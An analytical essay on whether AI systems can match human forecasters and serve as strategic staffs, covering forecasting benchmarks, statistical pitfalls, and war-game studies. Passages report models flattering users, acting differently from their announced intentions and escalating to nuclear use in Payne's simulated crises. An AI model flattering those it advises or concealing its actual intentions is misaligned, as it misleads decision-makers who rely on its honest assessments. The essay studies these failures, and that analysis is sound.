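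We can learn even less about advisors from the studies of leaders, because leaders rarely analyze anything alone. In Sweden, academic economists and lawyers score higher than the politicians whom people in those professions often advise. Suppose a staff finds the best option in 50% of cases, the leader independently finds it in 10%, and she recognizes it whenever either of them finds it. Together they find the best option in 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 55% of cases. Doubling the leader's rate to 20% would raise their combined rate to 60%, while raising the staff's rate to 80% instead would raise it to 82%. A study of leaders would find a small benefit from ability even though the benefit from better advice was large.

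The leader's ability could matter more than the staff's. If the staff always includes the best option in a list of ten, and the leader's skill is in picking it out, a better staff would add little. An able leader may also choose better advisors, so part of what looks like her own effect may be theirs.

To measure an advisor's effect on results, researchers would need cases where the advisor left suddenly, for reasons unrelated to events, while the leader stayed. Jones and Olken studied sudden departures of heads of government, but nobody seems to have done the same for advisors. Presidents and prime ministers often replace their advisors, but frequently because a policy has already failed.

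## How AI systems compare with human forecasters

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They contrast forecasting with chess, where fast calculation decides games and a person paired with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. They think few real-world tasks are like chess, and that the best political forecasters are already close to the limit of how accurate forecasts can be.

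An AI system that only matched the best human forecasters would not refute the skeptics, because two forecasters who have both reached the limit of what can be predicted will tie. To count against the skeptics' prediction, a system would have to beat a team of trained forecasters with ordinary software on political questions, by more than the team could gain by fixing its calibration. The clearest sign would be that a team that could see the AI's forecast still did no better than copying it, as has happened in chess.

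### ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a tie in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In each round of ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test, AI systems answer 500 questions about future events. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are "market questions" from four public forecasting platforms. The score is the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which is 50 for someone who always says 50% and 100 for a perfect forecaster.

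The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and uses another model to combine forecasts from several language models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the observed one about 41% of the time. The equivalent figures for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were about 15%. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In an earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute had extrapolated that AI systems would match superforecasters overall in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

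The human forecasts in this comparison are old and few. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), recomputes the scores from the public data. Thirty-nine superforecasters made one forecast per question on 21 July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have since resolved. The AI systems answered different questions up to two years later. To make the scores comparable, the institute subtracts the squared error of the market's own price on each market question. By that measure, the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 on the Brier score and the AI system Cassi beat it by 0.022. The uncertainty around each figure is several times larger than Cassi's lead of about 0.005.

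For market questions, ForecastBench gave both the AI systems and the superforecasters a crowd's forecast, the platform's price from ten days before their own forecasts were due. One superforecaster wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. Dominus calculated how useful it was to have the price.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
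| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The institute's own models did barely better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the market price, and when they were given it, they did worse than if they had copied it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. Those models lacked the search tools that Cassi uses, and Cassi improved on the price by about as much as the superforecasters did. But a government planning a secret raid has no market price to start from, and ForecastBench provides little evidence of how well the best systems would do without one.

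Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, also objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas teams that discuss and update do better. It adds that few of the questions are geopolitical. The Forecasting Research Institute's own examples of market questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. But the comparison favors the humans in one way. As a commenter on an earlier announcement by the institute pointed out, it sets a single AI system against the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member.

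### Bots against a professional team

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that come closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's conditions. It picks ten professional forecasters for their past accuracy, gives them three days on each question, and lets them see and discuss one another's forecasts. They compete against the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. Metaculus takes the median forecast of each team on most questions and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

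The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bot team and the human team gave to what actually happened. Zero means a tie. The last column of the table converts each average score into the approximate probability that the bots gave to an outcome that occurred when the professionals gave it 70%. The newest figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

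| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The bots closed nearly all of the gap within a year. As late as February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would not pass its professionals until mid-2027. In spring the uncertainty range for the average was −4.87 to 2.37, which corresponds to 67% to 72% in the last column. So on these questions, the data fit a bot team far ahead of the professionals about as poorly as one far behind. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

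According to Metaculus, the spring comparison used 99 questions, all due to resolve by May. They covered elections, geopolitics, business, science, sport and cryptocurrencies, so the average score reflects much besides politics. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. The bots did worse than the humans on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, such as the price of gasoline, though the samples were small. Metaculus did not give the bots market prices, but they could search the web and may have found prices for some questions.

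The tournament is also a less clean test of people against machines than it looks. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), on the blog Telling the Future, notes that top human forecasters already use AI for research. If the professionals in the tournament did so, a tie means that people with AI help did no better than bots alone. That would match half of the chess pattern, and the other half would be a bot team winning outright.

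### An AI wins a public contest

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. The best AI system in the spring Cup had come third. The contest lasts about four months, and its questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centers and what Brent crude oil would cost. For other recent Cup questions, one bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

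Some of that is political, but it mostly tests how closely entrants follow public events. The people who enter are also not necessarily the best in the world. Points go to those who are closest to the truth for longest, which rewards entering early and updating often, and a bot can do both on every question without tiring. Frequent updating went with accuracy among human forecasters too, so this is a real advantage, but it is little evidence of insight. Metaculus often reveals the crowd's forecast partway through a question, so people and bots could probably both rely on it. A ranking also does not show how big the lead was. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, calls such wins "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

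### How a good score can mislead

Leaked answers make any forecaster look good. If a model learned from text written up to June, asking it to "forecast" an election held in May tests its memory. A model trained only on text from before the election can also get the result if its search tool returns a page updated after the vote. Developers run this risk when they tune bots on past questions, as several companies do. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid most of this problem by asking about events that have not happened yet.

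The Financial Times replayed the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024 and limited what the AI system could know. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market and said it had relied heavily on market-based trackers, while Superforecasters beat both. In September 2025 they held at 100% for a rate cut while the market was in the low 90s, but that is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Moving from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by 0.006 if the cut comes and worsens it by 0.15 if it doesn't, so the move improves the expected score only if the true chance of a cut is above 96%, which a single cut cannot show.

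Developers who enter more systems are also more likely to have one score well by luck. If 20 systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each has an independent 10% chance of outscoring them by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. After Dominus corrected for having run 527 tests, no entry demonstrably beat the market price. Cassi and the superforecasters each beat it when tested alone, which is a fair test because others had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis.

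Stories of betting profits have the same weakness, because few people write about the developers who lost money. The Hindustan Times article mentions a developer of one forecasting bot who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi.

The tournaments also have too few questions. Given how much the scores varied in spring, Metaculus would need about 830 questions answered by both teams to tell a true gap of 1.25 points from a tie. At a hundred per season, that would take about eight seasons, and by then the bots would be very different.

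Averages can also hide a weakness on exactly the questions that matter to strategists. Suppose that 80 of 100 questions concern prices and statistics and 20 concern what governments will do:

| | Prices and statistics (80) | Governments (20) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team's Brier score | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.126 |
| AI system's Brier score | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.126 |

A foreign ministry should prefer the human team, even though its average score is identical to the AI's. The Forecasting Research Institute says that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, which reward looking things up and calculating base rates. Easy questions also make the averages less informative. On about half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price is already within five points of 0 or 100%, so any competent forecaster scores well on them.

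### Is there room above the best people?

A tie with human forecasters leaves open whether AI systems will stop near the human level or go past it. Daniel Reeves thinks they may stop. He co-wrote a 2010 study with Goel and others, which found that prediction markets were only about 3% more accurate than simple statistical models on American football games and 6% more accurate on film revenues. If a crowd with money at stake can barely improve on a simple formula, perhaps no forecaster can improve on it by much. Scott Alexander, replying in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, puts the odds at 70 to 30 that AI will end up far beyond the best human forecasters.

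Much of the dispute is about what those percentages measure. The study used root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared miss. On games between a winning and a losing team, a model that used only which team was at home had an error of 15.1 points. One that also used the teams' records had an error of 13.5, and a prediction market had an error of 13.0. Alexander points out that across all the games, moving from the better model to the market reduced the error half as much as adding information about which teams were playing and how good they were, so the market's advantage no longer sounds trivial. The simple film model also already used the number of screens a film would open on and how often people had searched for it, so it could tell a blockbuster from an art-house release.

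The percentage cannot settle the matter by itself, because luck makes up an unknown part of the error. If luck contributes a typical miss of *L* points and the forecaster's own mistakes contribute *m*, the total is

√(*L*² + *m*²).

The same 3 to 4% difference could mean that the market has removed all of the model's removable error or only a small part of it, depending on *L*. If *L* is 13.0, the drop from 13.5 to 13.0 reaches the limit, and the market has no mistakes left to remove. If *L* is 10, the model's own mistakes come to 9.1 points and the market's to 8.3, so the market has removed less than a tenth of what was removable.

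Alexander also argues that sport is a poor guide to politics. Leagues cap salaries and share out talent to keep games close, whereas nothing keeps war and peace equally likely. Goel, Reeves and their co-authors had anticipated this objection and had checked lopsided games separately, finding that the market's advantage was still small. Alexander replies that geopolitics is clearly more predictable. Betting markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 on the Brier score in sport, while Metaculus's professionals beat it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions.

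That shows that the questions are easier to predict than football games, but not that anyone could forecast them better than the professionals. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which puts the professionals at about 0.12. If every event had a true chance of either 86% or 14%, and the professionals always knew which, they would score 0.12 on average and no forecaster could do better.

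His estimates of the room are openly rough. On a scale where an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters 35 and perfect foresight 100, he asks where AI would end up if it improved on people by as much as some earlier advance did:

- The gain that markets made over simple models puts it at 56.
- The lead that an elite team called Samotsvety claims over ordinary superforecasters puts it at 65.
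- The distance that chess programs have put between themselves and human champions puts it at 85.

Alexander then imagines a market that stands at 50% on an event that will happen. AI systems at those levels would on average give it a 54%, 56% and 62% chance. Alexander finds this exciting, and it may be for somebody who wants to know whether a chance is 55% or 75%. But the leader who needs a 60% chance to order the raid would change her mind only in the most optimistic case, at 62%. The chess comparison is also the weakest of the three, because forecasting involves a great deal of luck and chess involves none.

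The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress and to which Alexander also belongs, answered Narayanan and Kapoor directly in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level, since people's skill varies and better forecasters keep overtaking the best. It argues that someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have wrongly pointed to professional pundits, and someone in 2010 to individual superforecasters. This is a good reason to distrust any claim that the current best is the limit, but it does not show how much improvement is left. Sprinters also keep breaking records, but by shrinking margins. The group concedes that the room for improvement in forecasting "may not be very much".

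The Metaculus results allow a crude estimate of the minimum room for improvement on the professionals' forecasts. If two forecasters have the same Brier score but differ by *d* on a typical question, averaging their forecasts improves the score by *d*²/4. So if the professionals had already been as accurate as possible given what anyone could know, an equally accurate bot team would have had to agree with them on every question, and it did not. The spread of scores in spring suggests that when the professionals said 70%, the bots were typically around 12 points away. Averaging the two would then improve the score by about 0.004. That gain is small, but a forecaster who understood why the two teams disagreed would gain more.

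There are also signs of a plateau. No bot in the spring top ten was clearly ahead of the others, and combining more than ten bots made the forecasts worse. A hobbyist who spent under 150 hours on his bot won the September Cup, beating four startups that had raised more than $15 million in total. If the unpredictability of the world limits accuracy, good forecasters near that limit should have similar scores. But the scores could also be similar because the bots are built on the same few language models. In Metaculus's survey, all ten of the best-placed respondents used recent GPT-5 models. Metaculus also tested eight language models in a standard version and a version that reasoned for longer, and the longer-reasoning version did better in all eight cases. Those bots still scored below the professionals, so the result does not show that more reasoning would help a bot that already matched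 them.

### Years ahead, and what a choice would lead to

On questions that resolve within weeks or a few months, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human teams they have been tested against. Nobody has shown that they are clearly better, and nobody has isolated enough geopolitical questions to tell whether they are better on those. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, but by a much smaller margin than in 2025. A tie may still be worth a lot to a government, especially when it has to decide quickly. Human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week to produce a forecast, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

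Strategy often depends on longer horizons, where there is almost no evidence on AI. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks humans still have an edge in forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander says the ideal test would be to ask an AI with no knowledge of recent events to forecast them. It would be hard to ensure that no information about those events had leaked into its training data.

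Forecasts of AI progress give reason for caution, because Alexander says the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. He counts this as a failure, although some 5% events do happen, and he notes that all these misses may be one large correlated error. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works while the world changes slowly. The method could fail in the same way, for both people and AI, when a state suddenly acquires a new weapon or an alliance collapses after forty years.

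About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully grasp the idea of a condition. Researchers there told him they expected gradual improvement and that the systems were probably still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is preparing a better test.

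AI systems could have an advantage over human forecasters in separating the effect of a blockade from the effect of the crisis that prompted it. This requires considering many combinations of circumstances. With ten yes-or-no factors, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations for each option. No human team would work through them all, but an AI system could do so easily. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

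Checking the answers is the harder part, so the institute's researchers are turning to simulation, as Tetlock and colleagues suggested for training forecasters. They are using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. They can reload a saved game, change a single decision and play on many times to see what that decision caused. A high score would show that a system can tell a cause from a coincidence in a game with fixed rules, but not whether it can do so for a real blockade.

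## What an AI staff could add besides better forecasts

Besides forecasting, a leader's staff invents plans, notices when two ministries are working against each other, drafts orders, and reminds the leader in the sixth month of a war what she wanted in the first. AI systems might do this other work better than a good human team even if they never forecast much better.

### The same odds and a better plan

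Suppose a state gains 100 units if an operation succeeds and loses 150 if it fails. The ratio of gain to loss is the same as in the hostage raid, so the state should again go ahead only if the chance of success is above 60%. If that chance is *p*, going ahead is worth 250*p* − 150 units on average. A staff that estimates the chance at 65% will recommend going ahead. If the true chance is 55%, going ahead loses 12.5 units on average, and an advisor that corrects the estimate prevents that average loss. If the staff estimates 80% and the true chance is 85%, correcting the estimate changes nothing, because the state goes ahead either way.

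Such corrections matter only near the threshold. Imagine that the true chances in a state's decisions are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and that the staff's estimates are always ten points too high or ten points too low. The staff then gets one decision in ten wrong and loses an average of 12.5 units on each. An advisor that is always off by five points gets one in twenty wrong and loses half as much on each, which saves about 0.94 units per decision. Over a hundred decisions, that is nearly the value of one extra success. But luck alone would typically move the total by about 600 units, so the gain would not be visible in the government's record.

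Nobody has counted how many decisions of this kind a state faces. Small ones, such as whether to expel a diplomat, are common, but if each matters a hundredth as much as a decision about war, the advisor has to improve a hundred of them to help the state as much as improving one decision about war would.

An advisor can help more by changing the plan than by correcting the estimate. For example, the state should refuse the operation with a 55% chance of success as planned. If the advisor finds an escape route that halves the loss from failure, from 150 to 75 units, going ahead is worth 55 − 34 = 21 units on average, even though the chance of success is still 55%.

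An AI staff can also draw up more plans. A human staff may bring a leader only three options because each takes days to work out. Suppose the value of possible plans follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and the staff's ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with the plans' real value. If the staff draws up three plans, the one it rates highest is worth about 4 units on average. If it draws up a hundred and judges them no better, the one it rates highest is worth about 12.5. Drawing up ten thousand would raise this only to about 19.

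The gain is smaller if the hundred plans are variations on the same three ideas. The plan the staff rates highest is also likely to be overrated. In this example, the staff would rate it at about 50 units, four times its real value. A leader who believed the ratings would get a better plan but a much more exaggerated idea of how good it was.

### Two hundred files

Senior officials also have limited attention. If a government has 200 foreign-policy issues open and its top officials can examine ten a week, each issue comes up every 20 weeks. A dispute that suddenly gets worse may wait ten weeks unless somebody interrupts the schedule. An AI staff could read all 200 files every night and bring forward the ten that had changed most. The officials would still examine only ten a week, but those ten would be more urgent. The choice of those ten would have a lot of influence over policy, so the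 officials would need to check now and then what the system was leaving out.

Some problems can be seen only by reading two files together. There are 19,900 possible pairs among 200 issues, and in most governments different people handle the two issues in a pair. *AI as Strategist*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2025), models this kind of problem in firms. In the model, each decision brings in revenue if it suits its own circumstances, and each pair of decisions brings in more if the two fit together.

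The hostage crisis can illustrate the model. The foreign ministry must decide what to offer the captors' foreign backers, and the finance ministry must decide what to do with the backers' money it has frozen. Each decision is worth 10 units if it is right in itself. The pair is worth another 20 if the decisions fit together, because diplomats can't offer to return money that the finance ministry has already paid out to victims of earlier attacks. When the ministries work apart, each is right 60% of the time and their choices fit 30% of the time, so the expected value is 6 + 6 + 6 = 18. An advisor who knows no more than either ministry notices the conflict, and the finance ministry gives way. Its chance of being right falls to 40%, but the decisions now always fit, so the expected value rises to 6 + 4 + 20 = 30.

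The finance ministry will give way only if it expects the foreign ministry to stick to its offer. Gans builds on work by the economist Eric Van den Steen, who defines a strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". In Van den Steen's theory, a strategist who doesn't control the main decisions has trouble guiding the rest, since people doubt the announced choices will hold. An AI advisor has no such control, so it would need the leader to back its proposals publicly. Gans adds that a strategist needs less formal authority where people already trust its analysis. His model contains no data, and he assumes that AI is strong where data is plentiful and weak where judgment matters most, so a government can't use the model to find out which of its decisions an AI would handle well.

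### Speed on both sides

If a leader has one day to decide, a staff that prepares her options in one hour instead of 18 gives her 23 hours to think instead of six.

That advantage shrinks if the other government also has an AI staff and uses the time it saves to act. If a rival makes a new demand every four hours, the leader has less time to consider each one than before. *AI as Strategist* (2026), a book chapter by the RAND researcher Mazarr that shares its title with Gans's paper, describes AI systems trading dozens of moves a day while the leaders they serve become helpless observers. Mazarr had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves in several scenarios, and he reports that even models aware of the risk of escalation could spiral toward conflict. He calls this evidence "admittedly anecdotal", but his warning doesn't depend on it, because a leader who fears falling behind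 has a reason to stop checking each move, whether or not the moves are good.

Speed is therefore most clearly useful to a state that faces a fixed deadline the opponent can't shorten, as when a hostage-taker has set a time. Otherwise, its value depends partly on agreements, such as a rule that each side waits at least a day before responding to a military move.

### Habits of people and institutions

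The fourth through eighth critiques that Betts collected concern how people and organizations distort strategy. An AI staff might partly solve each of these problems.

| Critique | What an AI staff might remove | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| People oversimplify complex choices | Limits on reading and memory | The leader must still absorb the advice |
| Governments misread foreign signals | Ignorance of the other side's language and history | The rival may misread signals too |
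| Plans go wrong when forces carry them out | Conflicting orders and late reports | Weather, exhaustion and broken equipment |
| Organizations pursue their own goals | An advisor's own stake in budgets and promotions | The army and ministries still have theirs |
| War takes over the policy it should serve | Forgetting the original aim and the agreed price | The public's anger and the leader's pride |

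An AI staff might also be more consistent. An official who requires a 50% chance of success when she is in a good mood and 75% when she isn't will approve an operation with a 70% chance only some of the time. At the stakes above, that operation is worth 25 units on average, so if she approves it half the time, she gives up an average of 12.5. A system that applied the same 60% threshold every day would always approve it and gain the full 25 on average.

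These advantages sound plausible because machines don't tire or seek promotion, but AI systems may have faults of their own. The best evidence about those faults comes from games.

### *Diplomacy* and a crisis near Taiwan

In 2022, researchers at Meta entered an AI system called Cicero in an anonymous online league for *Diplomacy*, a game in which seven players each run a European power before the First World War. Players negotiate by private message, then reveal their moves at the same time. Cicero combined a language model, which handled the messages, with a planning program that predicted what each player would do and chose moves in response. Over 40 games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

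Cicero's results are good evidence that a machine can negotiate and plan at the same time, but weaker evidence about staffs. The people played alone and had five minutes to negotiate each turn, which favors a system that can write to six rivals at once. Some of them still did better than Cicero. A team of people with an hour for each turn might have done much better.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with 214 professionals from the military, government, intelligence agencies and universities in a war game. The professionals worked in 48 teams, advising the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. A swarm of Chinese militia boats faced a carrier group, and each team recommended when to open fire and whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams planned what to do next.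 Three OpenAI models of the time received the same briefings and simulated whole teams, playing 80 games in each setup.

The game offered 21 actions. The number that a model chose about as often as the human teams did was 16 for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The more advanced models were less like the experts, but nobody can tell whether their choices were better or worse, because the designers deliberately gave the game no best action.

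Lamparth and colleagues also write that the imaginary players in the simulated discussions kept up a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did. A staff is useful partly because its members disagree, and partly because it can tell a cautious foreign leader from a reckless one. Later models may have improved at both, and these models were told to imitate a team of people rather than to give the best advice they could.

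Instructions did affect the simulated teams, sometimes perversely. When Lamparth and colleagues told GPT-3.5 in its briefing that the president's priorities were protecting American lives, limiting damage to the ships, and avoiding escalation, its teams fired on Chinese vessels more often.

### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested much newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at once. Occasionally the program replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one to simulate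 an accident.

The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning. Payne notes that this is three times as long as the 43 hours of recorded discussions among Kennedy's advisers during the missile crisis. An AI staff could clearly write far more analysis than a human one, but the results of the games are better evidence of the quality of that analysis. This table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

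| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back, and its opponents learned that they could push it. When the scenario named a final turn, it escalated sharply and won most of its games. If deadlines made no difference, all six of its wins would fall in the deadline games only about 3% of the time. Payne warns that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change. Still, a system whose willingness to escalate depends so much on how the problem is set up lacks the consistency that would make it a better staff. People also behave differently under deadlines, but the games don't allow a comparison between people and the model.

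The models misread each other much as governments do. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier failed to carry out a nuclear threat, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve, and Claude predicted that it would go no further than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened a full nuclear attack and won. A human analyst might have asked what a player one turn from defeat had left to lose, though many human analysts have also missed that question. In other games, GPT-5.2 treated Claude's habit of going further than it had announced as poor self-control, but Payne thinks it was deliberate.

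An AI advisor may also have goals of its own from training. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward answers that people rate highly, but he can't check this from outside the company. If he is right, the effect resembles the organizational problem in Betts's critiques, with a developer's preferences in place of an army's. A leader would find the developer's preferences harder to allow for, because she knows that generals favor bombers but may not know which preferences a model learned in training.

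At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that training may make concessions hard for the models, or that they see any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the scoring often made refusing to concede good play. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, a large enough lead in territory ended the game, and the conditions for victory did not count casualties. The result is better evidence of how readily the models pursue the goals they are given than of what they would advise a real president.

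### What a game can't measure

Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show whether an AI staff would do better or worse than a human one. Lamparth and colleagues had human players but no way to score their choices. Cicero played with humans and its play could be scored, but only in a game with fixed rules. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and proliferation as well as escalation, but it too evaluates what models tend to choose, not whether their choices are good.

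A better experiment, which none of these studies ran, would give an AI staff to half of a group of expert teams, have all the teams play the same crisis against opponents who didn't know which teams had one, and compare the results. Even that experiment would miss some of the AI staff's most likely advantages. Players who choose from a list of 30 options or 21 actions get no credit for thinking of another. Most games also don't include a finance ministry to coordinate with or a war long enough for players to lose sight of its purpose.

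A deeper problem is that somebody has to decide what counts as winning. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), concludes from the past decade of research that deep learning will master any task on which researchers can measure success, given enough data and computing power. Games have such a measure, but governments argue for decades over whether a war was worth fighting. Practice in simulated crises might therefore make systems excellent at winning simulations without making them better advisors. The paper lists as an open technical question what would enable AI to surpass people at devising strategy. That admission carries some weight because Pruet and colleagues work for a company that sells AI systems.

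Several national security leaders said in interviews that institutions' ability to absorb AI mattered more than the technology. The former navy secretary Richard Danzig compared an army that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

### Advisors that agree too much

Skeptics also worry that AI systems flatter their users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT because it praised and agreed with users too much. A strategic advisor with the same fault could be worse than no advisor.

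Suppose a leader thinks her plan has a 50% chance of success and asks for an opinion. An honest staff endorses 80% of plans that would succeed and 30% of those that would fail, so its approval should raise her estimate to about 73%. A flattering advisor endorses 95% of the good plans and 80% of the bad ones, so its approval should raise her estimate only to 54%. If she trusts the flatterer as much as she would trust the honest staff, she will raise her estimate to 73%, which is above the 60% she needs to go ahead. At the stakes in the earlier example, she then loses about 14 units on average. Without any advice, she would have called the operation off.

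Human advisors flatter leaders too, often with more at stake, because a leader can end their careers. An AI's flattery may be easier to get around. The leader can ask for the best case against her plan, or present the plan as a rival's idea and ask what is wrong with it. She can also open a new session with no record of her preferences, whereas a chief of staff can't forget them. These methods work only if she wants to hear the objections.

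### The war with Iran

*In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argues that AI failed at strategy in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. Marcus cites a diplomat from a country outside the conflict who thought Washington had underestimated Iran's resilience, overestimated the chances of regime change and failed to foresee Iran's countermoves. The diplomat said AI seemed to have helped with operations but not with strategy.

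Marcus gives three reasons why this might be so: generative AI lacks a robust model of how the world works, does badly in situations unlike those in its past data, and flatters its users. He can imagine senior officials at the Department of War falling for the flattery.

The evidence for this is thin. Marcus calls the piece a "hot take", doesn't name the diplomat, and says he is paraphrasing from memory, probably imperfectly. In his paraphrase, the diplomat only presumes that the United States used AI in its strategy. The piece doesn't identify an AI system, an office that used one for strategy, or a question a planner asked. If the war went as badly as the diplomat thinks, it may be that nobody consulted an AI about the war's aims, that the AI gave poor advice, or that officials ignored good advice, as they did before the Iraq war.

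A reader commented under the post that just before the war started, he had asked DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, how likely the United States was to replace Iran's regime with one it could tolerate. The model put the odds at basically zero. He suggested that the administration might not have been using AI enough. One stranger's recollection is weak evidence, and the model was less likely to flatter him than the planners because he had no power over the war and no plan to defend. But his anecdote is as strong as the diplomat's, and it supports the opposite conclusion. We would need dated records of the planners' questions and the system's answers to decide between them.

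AI systems now match strong human forecasters on many short-range political questions, which is hard to reconcile with Marcus's idea that they have no useful picture of the world. His point about new situations is stronger. A system trained on the past should do worst in a war that breaks with precedent, and human staffs have also made some of their worst mistakes in such wars.

### Two firms

Barak and Edelman compare two imaginary companies, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisors, and one run entirely by AI. They expect the AI-run company to have little advantage, if any. They admit that an AI chief executive might have a superhuman version of the gut feeling that some great executives seem to have, but they see no evidence for this in the successes of deep learning so far.

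One skeptical argument concerns how an AI advisor would learn to plan decades ahead. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and gets a reward at the end. If every step carries a 10% risk of a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through 50 steps, so the longer the plan, the less often the system learns anything useful from the result. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, could return to a position and try another move, but nobody can do that with a company or a war. The argument applies much less to an AI that drafts options, finds conflicts between ministries and checks orders, since people can judge most of that work soon after it is done.

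Even if Barak and Edelman are right that a firm run entirely by AI would do little better than one with a human chief executive and AI staff, the AI staff could be worth a great deal. Suppose a firm run by people alone earns 100, one with a human chief executive and AI staff earns 150, and one run entirely by AI earns 155. Adding the AI staff raises earnings by 50, and handing the whole firm to AI raises them by only 5 more. Barak and Edelman think AI advisors might help leaders set strategy by simulating the effects of a decision, though they see more evidence that AI is useful once somebody has set the strategy.

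A commenter on their essay objects that showing most elaborate plans fail is not enough, because an AI needs only one unusually good strategy to gain a large advantage. The objection is partly right, since in the example of the hundred plans the gain came entirely from the best one. But someone still has to recognize that plan among the others, and in Barak and Edelman's first firm that person is a human with limited time. If the AI-run firm can make 200 sound decisions in a day and the human chief executive can review 20, she will have to delegate the rest or leave them undone. Mazarr cites evidence that people who can hand tiring and uncertain thinking to AI often do, which is called "cognitive surrender". The human-led firm may then end up leaving most of its decisions to AI, as its rival does.
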